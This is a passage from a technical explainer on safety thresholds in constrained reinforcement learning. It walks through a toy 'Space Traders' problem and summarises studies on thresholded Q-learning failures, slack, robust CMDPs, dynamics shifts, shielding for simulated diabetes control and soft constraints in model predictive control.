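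The agent will now take the Direct route home in every case, so at A it can choose only among ID, DD and TD. Of these, only ID meets the threshold. It has the same success rate as DI, 0.90, but takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5.

In this case the mistake wastes time, but the agent still meets the threshold. A small change to the problem would make it miss the threshold. If the Indirect route out were closed, the agent would still plan to return by the Direct route. Its best remaining policy would then be DD, whose success rate of 0.81 is below the threshold, even though DI would still be available and would meet it.

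Ding and colleagues trained the agent 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each. They then repeated the experiment with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, so that lucky or unlucky missions late in training had little effect on the estimates.

| Learning rate | DI (best) | ID | II | IT (misses the threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Falling to zero | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

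With less noise, the agent made the same mistake every time. The structural fault therefore leads to ID, and noise explains the other results, including the one run that ended at the best policy.

### Three attempted repairs

Ding and colleagues first redesigned the rewards. The agent loses a point on the success objective whenever a mission fails, so the threshold becomes 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76. An agent that reaches B by the Direct route has a running total of −0.1, the average result of that trip. The Direct route home adds 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which is below the threshold. The Indirect route adds 1.0, for a total of 0.9, so the agent chooses it and ends up with DI.

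This repair works only if the failure penalty arrives immediately. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the penalty for a failed Direct trip, the running total at B was zero again and the agent went back to ID. A designer can't always solve this with better rewards, because the structure of the environment determines which risks are included in the running total.

Their next method, MOSS, keeps statistics about all episodes. It records how often missions reach each state, p, and the average result of the missions that don't. At B, where missions that never arrive have a success of zero, the estimated success rate for the whole policy is

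p × (success rate of the route home)

If 90% of missions reach B, this gives 0.90 for the Indirect route home and 0.81 for the Direct one, so the agent correctly chooses Indirect.

MOSS failed on a version of Space Traders with the travel times of the two trips swapped. ID is then the best policy, taking 15.5 units compared with 18.7 for DI, but MOSS never found it. Its statistics include exploratory missions, in which the agent tries riskier routes, so p stays below 1 even if the agent's preferred route to B is perfectly safe. If p is 0.95, the Direct route home appears to give 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is below the threshold. MOSS ended with exactly the same mix of policies on both versions, which suggests that its success on the original was partly luck.

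With the last method, the agent chooses one of the nine complete policies at the start of each mission and sticks to it, so it makes no decisions at B. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best policy.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1 | 0 |
| Redesigned rewards | 10 | 20 |
| Redesigned rewards, with an extra state | 0 | 0 |
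| MOSS | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS, with travel times swapped | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing a complete policy | 14 | 20 |

In the journal version of the study, Ding and colleagues tested complete policies on all the variants with a falling learning rate and reported only one failed run. But the method has to learn a value for every deterministic policy, which is possible only in the smallest environments. They also describe K-learning, a 2024 algorithm that bases each choice on the whole path so far. It usually finds the best policy, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

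Ding and colleagues point out that these results don't discredit all earlier work on value-based methods. Many of those methods use weighted sums, judge each episode separately, or apply only to problems without randomness. The standard test problems have also contained little randomness, which may be why the fault went unreported for so long.

### Why small errors matter more at a threshold

Choosing between complete policies removes the structural fault, so the six failures at a constant learning rate must come from noise. With a learning rate of 0.01, each estimate depends mainly on the last few hundred times the agent tried that policy. For DI, this gives a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the gap between its true success rate of 0.90 and the threshold of 0.88. DI's estimate will therefore be below the threshold about a sixth of the time. TI and IT, with true rates of 0.85, will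 appear to meet the threshold about an eighth of the time.

Some errors were even larger. In one run, DD's estimated success rate twice rose above 0.88 after several unlikely successes in a row, although its true rate is 0.81. Both times, the agent temporarily ranked DD as the best policy.

Under a weighted sum, such errors do limited damage. If an error of ε in one action's score is enough to make the agent prefer it, the action's true score can be at most ε below the best one. A threshold offers no such protection. Take an example based on one by Ding and colleagues, in which the first number must be above 8.8 and missing that level costs 100 points:

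| Action | True values | Estimated values | True score with the threshold | Estimated score with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| B | (8.5, 6) | (9, 6) | −94 | 6 |

An error of 0.5 makes B look better by one point, and the agent loses 99 points by choosing it. If the score were the sum of the two numbers, A would score 15 and B 14.5, so the agent could lose at most half a point from the same error.

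Noise can also distort what the agent learns about earlier states. Suppose the agent keeps switching at B between the Indirect route and Teleport, choosing each half the time. Taking the Indirect route from A will then seem to lead to a success rate of 0.925 in 17 units of time. That looks safe and faster than ID, but it is an average of two policies, and neither achieves it. II takes 22 units, and IT succeeds only 85% of the time. Ding and colleagues call this kind of problem value interference. They expect noise to be even worse with neural networks, which add their own errors.

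### Errors that stop an agent from acting

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues had already identified the problem with noisy estimates. Their agents had a main task and a second objective that penalized changes to the environment. The researchers tried several ways of choosing actions based on lexicographic ordering, and judged the agents by a separate measure of the behaviour they wanted.

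Noise in its impact estimates could stop a low-impact agent from acting. Suppose a robot has an impact limit of 1, and carrying a box has an average impact of 0.9. After a few unlucky trips, the robot's estimate of that average rises to 1.05. Carrying boxes now seems to exceed the limit, so the robot does nothing, which has an impact of zero.

The robot may then stay idle because it stops taking any action whose impact it overestimates, and so gets no new data to correct the estimate. Underestimates do get corrected, because the robot keeps taking those actions and collecting data. Exploration during training can correct overestimates too, but an agent that has finished training no longer explores. Once unlucky results have led it to overestimate the impact of every useful action, the robot does nothing and still meets its threshold.

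A tighter limit makes this more likely. If the limit is zero, any positive estimate rules out an action, however small the error behind it. Turner and colleagues' agents also stopped acting at high penalty weights, but that was because the penalty was too large. Here the limit may be reasonable and only the estimates are wrong.

### Using slack instead of a fixed threshold

Li and Czarnecki (2018, *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*) looked for a version that would work with neural networks. They found that even a very small estimation error can make clipping fail. Suppose a collision gives a reward of −1, the safety threshold is −0.2 and γ is 0.99. A safe state has a clipped value of −0.2. If the network estimates it as −0.203, the state before it gets 0.99 × (−0.203) ≈ −0.201 and appears to miss the threshold. An error of just over 0.002 is enough.

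They also warn that the original algorithm can produce arbitrarily bad policies, even when some policy meets the threshold from every state. The algorithm therefore suits only problems where small local mistakes are acceptable.

Their own method stores unclipped values and replaces the threshold with a slack, δ. In each state, the agent may take any action whose value is within δ of the highest. If the network's estimates are all too low by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. The method guarantees only a weak minimum level of performance, because the agent can use the slack again at every step. The total shortfall can approach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99.

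Li and Czarnecki trained simulated cars to cross a junction in random traffic. The car first ruled out impossible lane changes, then considered safety, then traffic rules, and finally speed and comfort. They compared this with an agent that maximized a weighted sum of the same rewards. A third agent used slack and also learned separately about the risk from each nearby vehicle. These are the violation rates over 1,000 test episodes:

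| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Slack, with separate vehicle risks | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

At one stage of training, the weighted-sum agent reduced its collisions by stopping abruptly in the road until all the traffic had gone. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without much improvement, though they accept that good weights might exist. The slack agents also benefited from fixed rules that handled two of their four objectives, and from a safety slack that the researchers adjusted by hand before testing. Even the best agent crashed in about one episode in 28.

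### A maze where no single threshold works

Tercan and Prabhu identified another failure that slack doesn't fix. Earlier work had shown that thresholded Q-learning fails when the agent earns rewards for the thresholded objective along the way, because it ignores what it has already received. They show that the method can also fail when the only reward for that objective comes at the end. This happens if the thresholded objective is to reach a goal and the open-ended objective gives the agent no reason to finish.

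In the paper's example, the agent has to reach a goal and should avoid bad tiles on the way. The direct route takes two steps but crosses a bad tile, while a detour to the right avoids it and takes four steps. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. Suppose γ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the value of that point by 10%.

| Position | Action | Value for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go straight, over the bad tile | 0.9 |
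| Start | Begin the detour | 0.729 |
| Beside the goal | Enter the goal | 1 |
| Beside the goal | Bump into the wall and stay put | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 1, only the final step into the goal meets it, so everywhere else the agent heads for the goal as fast as it can and crosses the bad tile. A threshold of 0.729 allows the detour, but it also allows bumping into the wall once the agent is beside the goal. Neither bumping into the wall nor entering the goal touches a bad tile, so the agent has no reason to prefer entering the goal and may never do so. Without discounting, delay doesn't change the values, so the agent can always put off finishing.

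The slack δ must be at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 to permit the detour but less than 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to rule out bumping into the wall, so no value works. Tercan and Prabhu show that the two requirements are compatible only if γ is below about 0.62, whereas designers usually choose values close to 1.

A longer maze causes problems even for an agent that wants to finish. It has four rows of bad tiles, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A sensible compromise is to avoid the worse tiles and cross the milder ones. But values rise as the agent approaches the goal, so a threshold low enough to permit a detour at the start also permits every later one. With slack, the pattern reverses because a detour near the goal gives up the most value. Slack large enough to permit that detour also permits every earlier one.

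Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the method by having the agent learn from the actions it would actually take, instead of assuming it would take the best ones, but its policy kept oscillating. They also tried giving the open-ended objective a threshold and then returning to the first objective to break ties. This change sometimes worked, but the results depended heavily on the two thresholds, and the change didn't solve the longer maze.

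### Adjusting the whole policy

Their main alternative is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, instead of choosing actions by comparing values in each state. It estimates how changing the parameters would affect each objective's total from the start of an episode. The threshold then applies to the whole policy, as the designer intended.

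The algorithm improves the most important objective until it reaches its threshold, then moves on to the next. Improving one objective may lower another, so the algorithm adjusts the direction of each change to protect what it has already achieved. An objective's gradient is the direction in which it rises fastest. A change at right angles to the gradient should leave the objective about level, but on a curved surface any sizeable step may lower it. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require each change to lie within 90° − Δ of the gradient of every objective they want to protect, so a larger Δ is more cautious. If no direction qualifies, the algorithm stops.

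They prove that, with small enough steps, this improves the current objective without lowering the more important ones, until it can't be improved safely. The proof assumes smooth, concave objectives, which neural-network policies generally don't have.

In a maze where the thresholded objective was to limit the penalties from bad tiles, seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When the thresholded objective was to reach the goal, four of ten did. In a third test, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a tree, judged on six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning failed. The policy-gradient method also failed with Δ set to zero, but worked with a suitable Δ. The policy-gradient method can therefore solve problems on which thresholded Q-learning fails, though not yet reliably.

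Noise is still a concern because the algorithm, as described, compares the total from a single episode with the threshold. That is reasonable in a maze where only the agent's own choices vary. But a Space Traders mission scores either 0 or 1 for success, never 0.88, so the algorithm would have to average many missions to determine whether the policy met the threshold.

Ding and colleagues also recommend policy-gradient methods for future work, because these avoid the faulty decision at B. Such methods usually learn randomized policies, which some applications can't accept. They cite a 2024 study in which the policies became nearly deterministic during training, and the researchers could remove the remaining randomness at deployment. In Space Traders, though, removing the randomness would give up the 80/20 mixture of TI and II, which is faster than DI.

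## What happens when the environment changes after the threshold is set?

A policy that met its limit may break it after the environment changes, and a new policy that meets it may perform much worse. If conditions get bad enough, no policy can meet the limit. A dynamics shift is a change in how the environment responds to actions, such as when a motor wears, a load gets heavier, or a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine. The best policy for a binding threshold is especially vulnerable to these shifts because it meets the limit with no margin.

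### Keeping the old policy

Suppose the success rate of planet A's teleporter on the outward trip falls from 0.85 to 0.80. The previously optimal mixture of 80% TI and 20% II now succeeds on 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 = 0.84 of missions, below the threshold of 0.88. The ship loses 160 shipments in every 1,000, when the threshold allows only 120. Its average time drops from 11.2 to 10.8 because more missions end before the return trip, so someone who monitored only the time would think the ship had improved.

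DI doesn't use the teleporter, so this change has no effect on it. But if the success rate of the Direct route out falls from 0.90 to 0.87, DI's success rate does too, and it misses the threshold by 0.01. II uses neither route and still succeeds every time. A fixed weight above 90 selects II, so a designer who had chosen such a weight wouldn't notice either change. But even before either change, that ship was taking 22 units of time, almost twice as long as the optimal mixture.

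### Choosing a new policy

The designer can also solve the problem again for the new conditions. After the teleporter deteriorates, the best randomized policy goes out by the Direct route, then returns by the Indirect route 85% of the time and by Teleport 15% of the time. It meets the threshold exactly and takes 13.17 units on average. The table shows the average time of the new optimal policy after each change.

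| Success rate that changes | Best randomized policy | Best single policy | Fixed weight of 100 | Fixed weight of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 14.5 (DI) | 22 (II) | 8.5 (TI, misses 0.88) |
| Teleport from A, 0.85 to 0.80 | 13.17 | 14.5 (DI) | 22 (II) | 22 (II) |
| Direct from A, 0.90 to 0.87 | 11.2 | 19.9 (ID) | 22 (II) | 8.5 (TI, misses 0.88) |

The change to the Direct route greatly affects a ship that must follow a single policy. As long as that route succeeds at least 88% of the time, DI qualifies and takes about 14 units. Just below 88%, DI no longer qualifies, and the next best policy, ID, takes 19.9 units. A ship that may randomize avoids this jump because it can correct a small shortfall with a small change to its mixture.

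Fixed weights can also lead to abrupt changes in policy. With a weight of 80, the best policy switches from TI to II when the teleporter deteriorates by only five percentage points, and the average time rises from 8.5 to 22.

A change in one part of the environment can also alter the best action in another part. Vamplew and colleagues reproduce a planning problem in which the first step leads to branch 1 with probability 0.2 and to branch 2 with probability 0.8. The goal is to minimize expense while keeping the overall success rate at 0.6 or higher.

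| Branch | Plan | Success rate | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 1.00 | 50 |
| 1 | Cheap | 0.50 | 10 |
| 2 | Careful | 0.75 | 30 |
| 2 | Give up | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to use the cheap plan on branch 1 and the careful plan on branch 2. Together, these plans succeed 70% of the time. Now suppose the probability of branch 1 rises to 0.7, but nothing within either branch changes. The same plans then succeed only 57.5% of the time, and the best choice becomes using the careful plan on branch 1 and giving up on branch 2.

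### Tests on simulated robots and patients

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained simulated robots to meet a limit and then altered the robots' bodies, for example by lengthening the pole that a cart had to balance or the thighs of a walking robot. As the alterations grew, the robots earned less reward and exceeded their limits by more. Across six tasks, one standard constrained method exceeded the limit by an average of 0.18 in altered environments that it hadn't trained on. That average excess is larger than the limits they list for individual tasks, which are 0.1 and 0.115.

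Medical control is a harder case because the relevant differences between patients are hidden. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, but its data doesn't include the patient's sensitivity to insulin, which affects the result. The researchers trained each policy on one patient for a given age group and type of diabetes, then tested it on nine others.

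They used two measures. Time in range is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which the researchers wanted above 80%. The risk index gives extra weight to dangerously low glucose, and they wanted it below 5. These are the results for four of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
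|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none met either target on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, had never learned to control glucose. A loss of ten percentage points means about 2.4 more hours a day outside the safe range. Test episodes also lasted seven simulated days instead of one, which may account for part of the drop.

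A small change doesn't always matter. *CORE-RL* (2026) tested a simulated car for 10,000 episodes in each setting, with a cost budget of 100. PPO failed the safety test in 20.1% of episodes under the original dynamics and in 19.7% under mildly randomized ones. But PPO ignores the cost, so this result gives little evidence about policies that training has pushed up to a limit. The paper's method is useful for checking any policy. For each setting, it calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, adjusted for the number of settings tested, and compares it with a tolerated rate of 5%.

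### When only the observations change

A policy can fail even if the environment responds to actions as before. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) slightly altered what simulated robots observed, as a faulty sensor might. The robots had to run quickly between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit, or run in a circle without leaving a safe region.

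At every step, one of their attacks chooses the small observation error that leads the robot to earn the most reward. Any policy that earns more than the best policy within the limit must break the limit. On the car's running task, the attack raised the reward from 561 to 625 and the cost from 0.16 to 184. As with the deteriorating teleporter, performance on the primary objective improved while safety got worse.

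Liu and colleagues also trained robots under attack. The table compares their standard method with robots trained against an attack that maximizes cost.

| Task | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | Trained under attack, attacked | Reward lost by that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.16 | 184.1 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone, running | 0.00 | 78.8 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1.30 | 120.7 | 5.3 | 12% |
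| Car, circling | 1.32 | 89.2 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone, circling | 4.55 | 20.0 | 11.2 | 56% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 4.47 | 80.6 | 9.0 | 35% |

The middle three columns show costs, the last two of them under the reward-maximizing attack. The last column compares rewards without an attack. Training under attack greatly reduced the costs in most tasks, but it also lowered the robots' reward by a tenth to more than half, even without an attack.

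These are worst cases, because the attacker knows the policy and picks the most damaging error every time. An attack that aimed to change the car's actions as much as possible in risky situations, rather than to raise its cost, raised its running cost only to 3.7. Ordinary sensor errors should usually do less harm than an attack designed to cause it. Still, the standard robots had a cost near zero before the attack, so a low average cost gave little protection against small errors at the wrong moments.

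### Requiring the limit to hold in every model

If designers can list the changes that might happen, they can plan for them in advance. A robust CMDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities P with an uncertainty set U, which contains every model that the designer considers possible:

maximize the lowest V_r(π, P) over all P in U, subject to V_c(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U

A less cautious version maximizes the reward in the normal model and applies only the limit to the whole set. In Space Traders, suppose U contains a teleporter that works 85% of the time and one that works 80% of the time. The weaker teleporter is always less safe, so the policy has to reach 0.88 with that one. The best such policy is the one that takes 13.17 units, so each mission takes an extra 1.97 units even if the teleporter never deteriorates.

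Mankowitz and colleagues trained agents in this way with three altered versions of each task. The agent acts only in the normal environment. At each step, a simulator also calculates the next state in each altered version, and training uses the worst of the predicted results. The Lagrange multiplier then responds to the worst-case cost. These are the averages on altered environments that none of the agents had trained on, where 1,000 is the highest possible reward:

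| Training | Reward | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 673 | 0.18 |
| Worst case for reward only | 708 | 0.17 |
| Worst case for cost only | 684 | 0.11 |
| Worst case for both | 734 | 0.10 |

Preparing for the worst reward did almost nothing for safety, so robustness on the primary objective doesn't carry over to the secondary one. The agents that prepared for the worst case on both objectives did better on both measures, but they still exceeded the limit by 0.10 on average. On one walking task, though, the robust agents stayed far below the limit, which suggests they were more cautious than necessary. An average excess can hide too much caution on some tasks and too little on others.

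### Why robust problems are hard to solve

In an ordinary CMDP, reward and cost come from the same environment, so an algorithm can combine them into the single reward r − λc. In a robust CMDP, the worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the cost, and then there is no single environment in which to optimize the combined reward. The duality gap may also be positive, as an earlier example showed.

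Even without a duality gap, the usual algorithm can get stuck. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues construct an example with two models in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024). At one policy, any small change that improves the primary objective in the first model makes the constraint worse in the second. The two effects cancel, so the Lagrangian is flat there and the algorithm stops, even though a completely different policy has a better Lagrangian. They prove that for any discount factor γ there is a problem where the difference is at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible total cost, or about 19% at γ = 0.99.

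Their alternative, the epigraph form, avoids adding the two effects together. It treats the primary objective as another limit and looks for the strictest version of that limit that some policy can meet:

1. Choose a target for the primary objective.
2. Find the policy whose largest violation, of either the target or the original limits, is as small as possible.
3. If the largest violation is above zero, relax the target. Otherwise tighten it.
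4. Repeat, halving the range of possible targets each time.

For the original Space Traders problem, the search starts with times between 0 and 22. No policy can meet the threshold in 11 units of time, but some can in 16.5, 13.75, 12.38, 11.69 and 11.34. None can in 11.17, so seven checks narrow the answer to between 11.17 and 11.34, a range that contains the true optimum of 11.2.

Step 2 is the difficult part. Kitamura and colleagues adjusted the policy a little at a time, always reducing whichever violation was largest. On random problems with five constraints, this method quickly found feasible policies with good results, while the Lagrangian method failed in some settings. They also proved that their method always comes close to the optimum.

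That proof was wrong, and they have since added an erratum that withdraws the guarantee. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while the best has 0.1. If the algorithm starts at the bad policy and takes small steps, it stays near that policy. The two models require conflicting changes, so avoiding the Lagrangian's sum of reward and cost doesn't remove every conflict.

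They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP, unless P = NP. This remains true when the worst transition probabilities can be chosen separately for every state and action, an assumption that makes many robust problems without limits tractable. Even deciding whether any policy is feasible is NP-hard. The epigraph form still restates the problem correctly, but step 2 has no general guarantee. Small adjustments work in some special cases, such as when every policy has only one worst set of transition probabilities.

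### How much does a safety margin cost?

A simpler protection is to train to a stricter threshold than the real one. Suppose the ship uses only TI and II and must still reach a success rate of 0.88 if the teleporter's falls to 0.80. It then needs to use II on 40% of missions, which means training to a threshold of 0.91. At 90 units of time per unit of success, the extra 0.03 raises the average time by 2.7 units, from 11.2 to 13.9.

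| Policy | Average time before any change | Success before any change | Success with Teleport from A at 0.80 | Success with Direct from A at 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% TI, 20% II | 11.2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Robust to the teleporter change | 13.17 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Trained to 0.91 | 13.9 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| DI | 14.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| II | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The robust policy is faster than the one with a margin because it prepares for one particular change. But it relies on the Direct route to do this, so if that route deteriorates instead, the robust policy misses the threshold when the original mixture would have met it. A robust policy can therefore be worse than a standard one when the environment changes in a way the designer didn't list.

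The right margin depends on how much the cost could rise. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves a simple bound for a policy that moves from a simulator to the real world:

real cost ≤ d + L × (expected error in the estimated environment)

L is the most that the cost can change per unit of error. If L is 50 and the expected error is 0.1, the cost can exceed the limit by at most 5, so a designer who needs the cost to stay at or below 25 should train to a limit of 20. More data from the real environment reduce the error, which makes this margin smaller. The method is hard to apply because designers rarely know L.

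Guaranteed bounds can also be too loose to use. Liu and colleagues bound the extra cost that observation errors can cause over an episode. Suppose γ is 0.99, each step costs at most 1, and an observation error changes the policy's action probabilities by at most one percentage point. Their bound on the extra cost is then about 980, although no discounted total can exceed 100, so a margin based on the bound would rule out every policy.

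A uniform margin is also wasteful if the designer understands some situations better than others. *SPiDR* (2025) trains a robot with many randomly varied simulators, measures how much their predictions of the next state differ, and adds a proportional penalty to the cost. A walking robot could therefore move normally on flat ground, where the predictions are similar, and keep further from its limit on a slope where they aren't. The method assumes that the predictions differ wherever the simulators are wrong, so it adds no margin if they all make the same mistake.

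### Margins that apply during use

Kwon and colleagues add their margin after training. Before the agent acts, a second model predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each likely action. Their system, which they call a shield, discourages any action predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit. If the probability that the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL is at most α, any action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α.

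The root mean square prediction error was 4.4 mg/dL, so a margin of 10 seems reasonable. However, the guarantee doesn't cover everything the system does. The shield makes risky actions less likely but doesn't forbid them. It also switches off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small prediction errors near the boundary made it recommend sugar repeatedly. In that part of the dangerous range, the patient depends on the original policy. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives sugar.

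Results on new patients were still good in most cases. For people with type 2 diabetes who used an insulin pump, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 percentage points, to 95%. For those without a pump, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 4.5 points but made glucose levels more variable. It couldn't make PCPO perform well, because it can only choose among actions the policy is likely to take. A cruder shield with fixed rules often made patients worse off, because its large corrections for high glucose led to low glucose, which it then corrected with food.

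*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) applies a similar idea to simulated robots with a cost limit of zero. While the robot is running, the shield estimates properties of the environment that the robot can't observe directly, so that it can adapt when they change.

### An environment that keeps changing

Motors wear out gradually, and traffic varies through the year. A non-stationary CMDP models these changes by letting the transition probabilities, rewards and costs depend on time. The designer has to decide whether the limit applies at every moment or to the average over the whole period.

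Suppose the teleporter works 85% of the time in the first half of the year and 80% in the second, and everyone knows this in advance. If the ship must reach a success rate of 0.88 in each half, its average time is 11.2 in the first half and 13.17 in the second, or 12.2 over the year. If only the annual average has to reach 0.88, the ship can lower its average time by taking more risk in the first half, when each extra unit of success takes more time. It uses TI until midyear, with a success rate of 0.85, and then a mixture of DI and II with a success rate of 0.91. The average time falls to 11.9, but customers in the first half get service below the threshold.

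Usually nobody knows about the change in advance, so the agent has to detect it. After the sudden fall from 0.88 to 0.84, the ship needs roughly 300 missions before the difference is twice the standard error of its estimate. By then it has lost about 12 more shipments than the limit allows. If it used only the last 50 missions, it would respond faster but raise many false alarms. A margin also helps, because it gives the operator time to notice a change before the policy breaks the limit.

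An agent can also keep learning after the change. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method keeps updating the multiplier during use, though the multiplier rises only after the cost does. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and improves it in the real environment. In five tasks, the researchers deliberately trained the starting policy under the wrong dynamics. In a separate test on a real machine, the final policy earned about twice the starting policy's reward, and the agent stayed within its limit throughout learning. This approach needs a starting policy that is still safe after the change, and a policy with no margin may not be.

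### When no policy can meet the limit

Control engineers have long dealt with limits that become impossible to meet. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from new measurements. If a disturbance pushes the system past a limit, there may be no plan that satisfies it. An optimizer with hard limits then returns no action, even though the disturbance needs correcting.

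Imagine a tank whose water level must stay below 100 cm. A surge raises it to 104 cm, and the pump can lower it by at most 3 cm per step. The level can't be below 101 cm after the next step, so the problem has no solution, although the controller should obviously run the pump. Engineers avoid this by softening the limit with a slack variable ξ, which measures how far the level exceeds it. (This differs from slack as a permitted shortfall from the best attainable value.) The controller then solves

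minimize energy + ρξ, subject to level ≤ 100 + ξ and ξ ≥ 0

This problem always has a solution. Physical limits stay hard constraints, because no penalty can make the pump run faster than its maximum. In *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) consider exact penalties, which ensure that a softened controller still meets its limits whenever possible.

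*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* explains that engineers usually make the penalty exact by including a large enough linear term, such as ρξ. If lowering the water by 1 cm uses 2 units of energy and ρ = 1, a controller that plans one step at a time never starts the pump. But the paper also gives an example where a large linear term may be harmful.

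A penalty that has worked well for years can become too small when the dynamics change. Suppose both Indirect routes in Space Traders start to fail 7% of the time, and a failed trip takes as long as a successful one. II is still the safest policy, but it now succeeds on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of missions, so no policy reaches the 0.88 threshold. A multiplier that updates after every round would rise forever, while TLO would still choose II.

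An exact penalty with κ = 100 was large enough before the change, when the multiplier was 90, but now it selects TT, which succeeds only 72% of the time. Each unit of success now takes more time to gain, at least 125 units. Since every policy incurs the penalty, the ship does best by accepting a larger one and saving time. An ordinary fixed weight of 100 also selects TT, switching from the safest policy to the riskiest. The designer would need a κ above about 244 to keep II.

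Softening a limit also removes a useful warning. When a hard limit becomes impossible to meet, the optimizer stops, and someone has to find out why. A softened controller keeps running, so operators need an alarm on ξ to tell a brief surge from a limit that the system can no longer meet.

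## Which does better in experiments, a hard threshold or a smooth penalty?

Neither does better in general. When the designer already knows the limit, methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier usually meet it with far fewer training runs than a search over fixed weights. But a well-chosen fixed weight often gives an equally good policy, and adaptive methods also have settings that can be chosen badly. Another option is a smooth penalty that grows faster as the harm gets worse. In one set of four small tasks, agents trained with the best of these penalties learned faster on one task than agents trained with a threshold, and usually ended up performing about as well.

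### Twenty weights and twenty step sizes

A small experiment in *Position* shows why a limit can be easier to work with than a weight. The researchers trained a simple classifier to sort 400 points into two equally common classes, on the condition that the average probability it gave to class 0 was at least 70%. They tried 20 numbers from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for updating a multiplier. These are some of the resulting averages:

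| Number tried | Used as a fixed weight | Used as a step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 70.0% |

None of the 20 weights brought the result within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five step sizes were the smallest, including zero, and the multiplier didn't grow enough before training ended. A step size mainly affects how quickly training reaches the answer, whereas a weight changes the answer itself. For example, the multiplier ended at 1.83 with step sizes of both 0.01 and 100.

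The comparison is limited because it tested no weights between 1 and 2.15, the range that contains 1.83. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search may well find a weight that works. Their result is therefore about how hard it is to find a good weight, and doesn't show that none exists.

The adaptive method classified 84% of the points correctly, compared with 74% for the fixed weight closest to the target. Part of that gap arises because the fixed weight pushed the average to 75%, further than the target required. Half the points belong to each class, so a classifier that has to overstate class 0 by more will tend to make more mistakes, whatever method trained it.

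### A problem that no weight can solve

*Position* also gives an example where a finer search wouldn't help. The problem is to choose an angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos x as small as possible, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Since cos x falls as x rises, the answer is the largest angle allowed, 30°.

With a fixed penalty, the problem becomes to minimize cos x + c × sin x. The multiplier at the correct answer is 0.577, but using it as the weight gives these totals:

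| Angle | cos x | sin x | cos x + 0.577 sin x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

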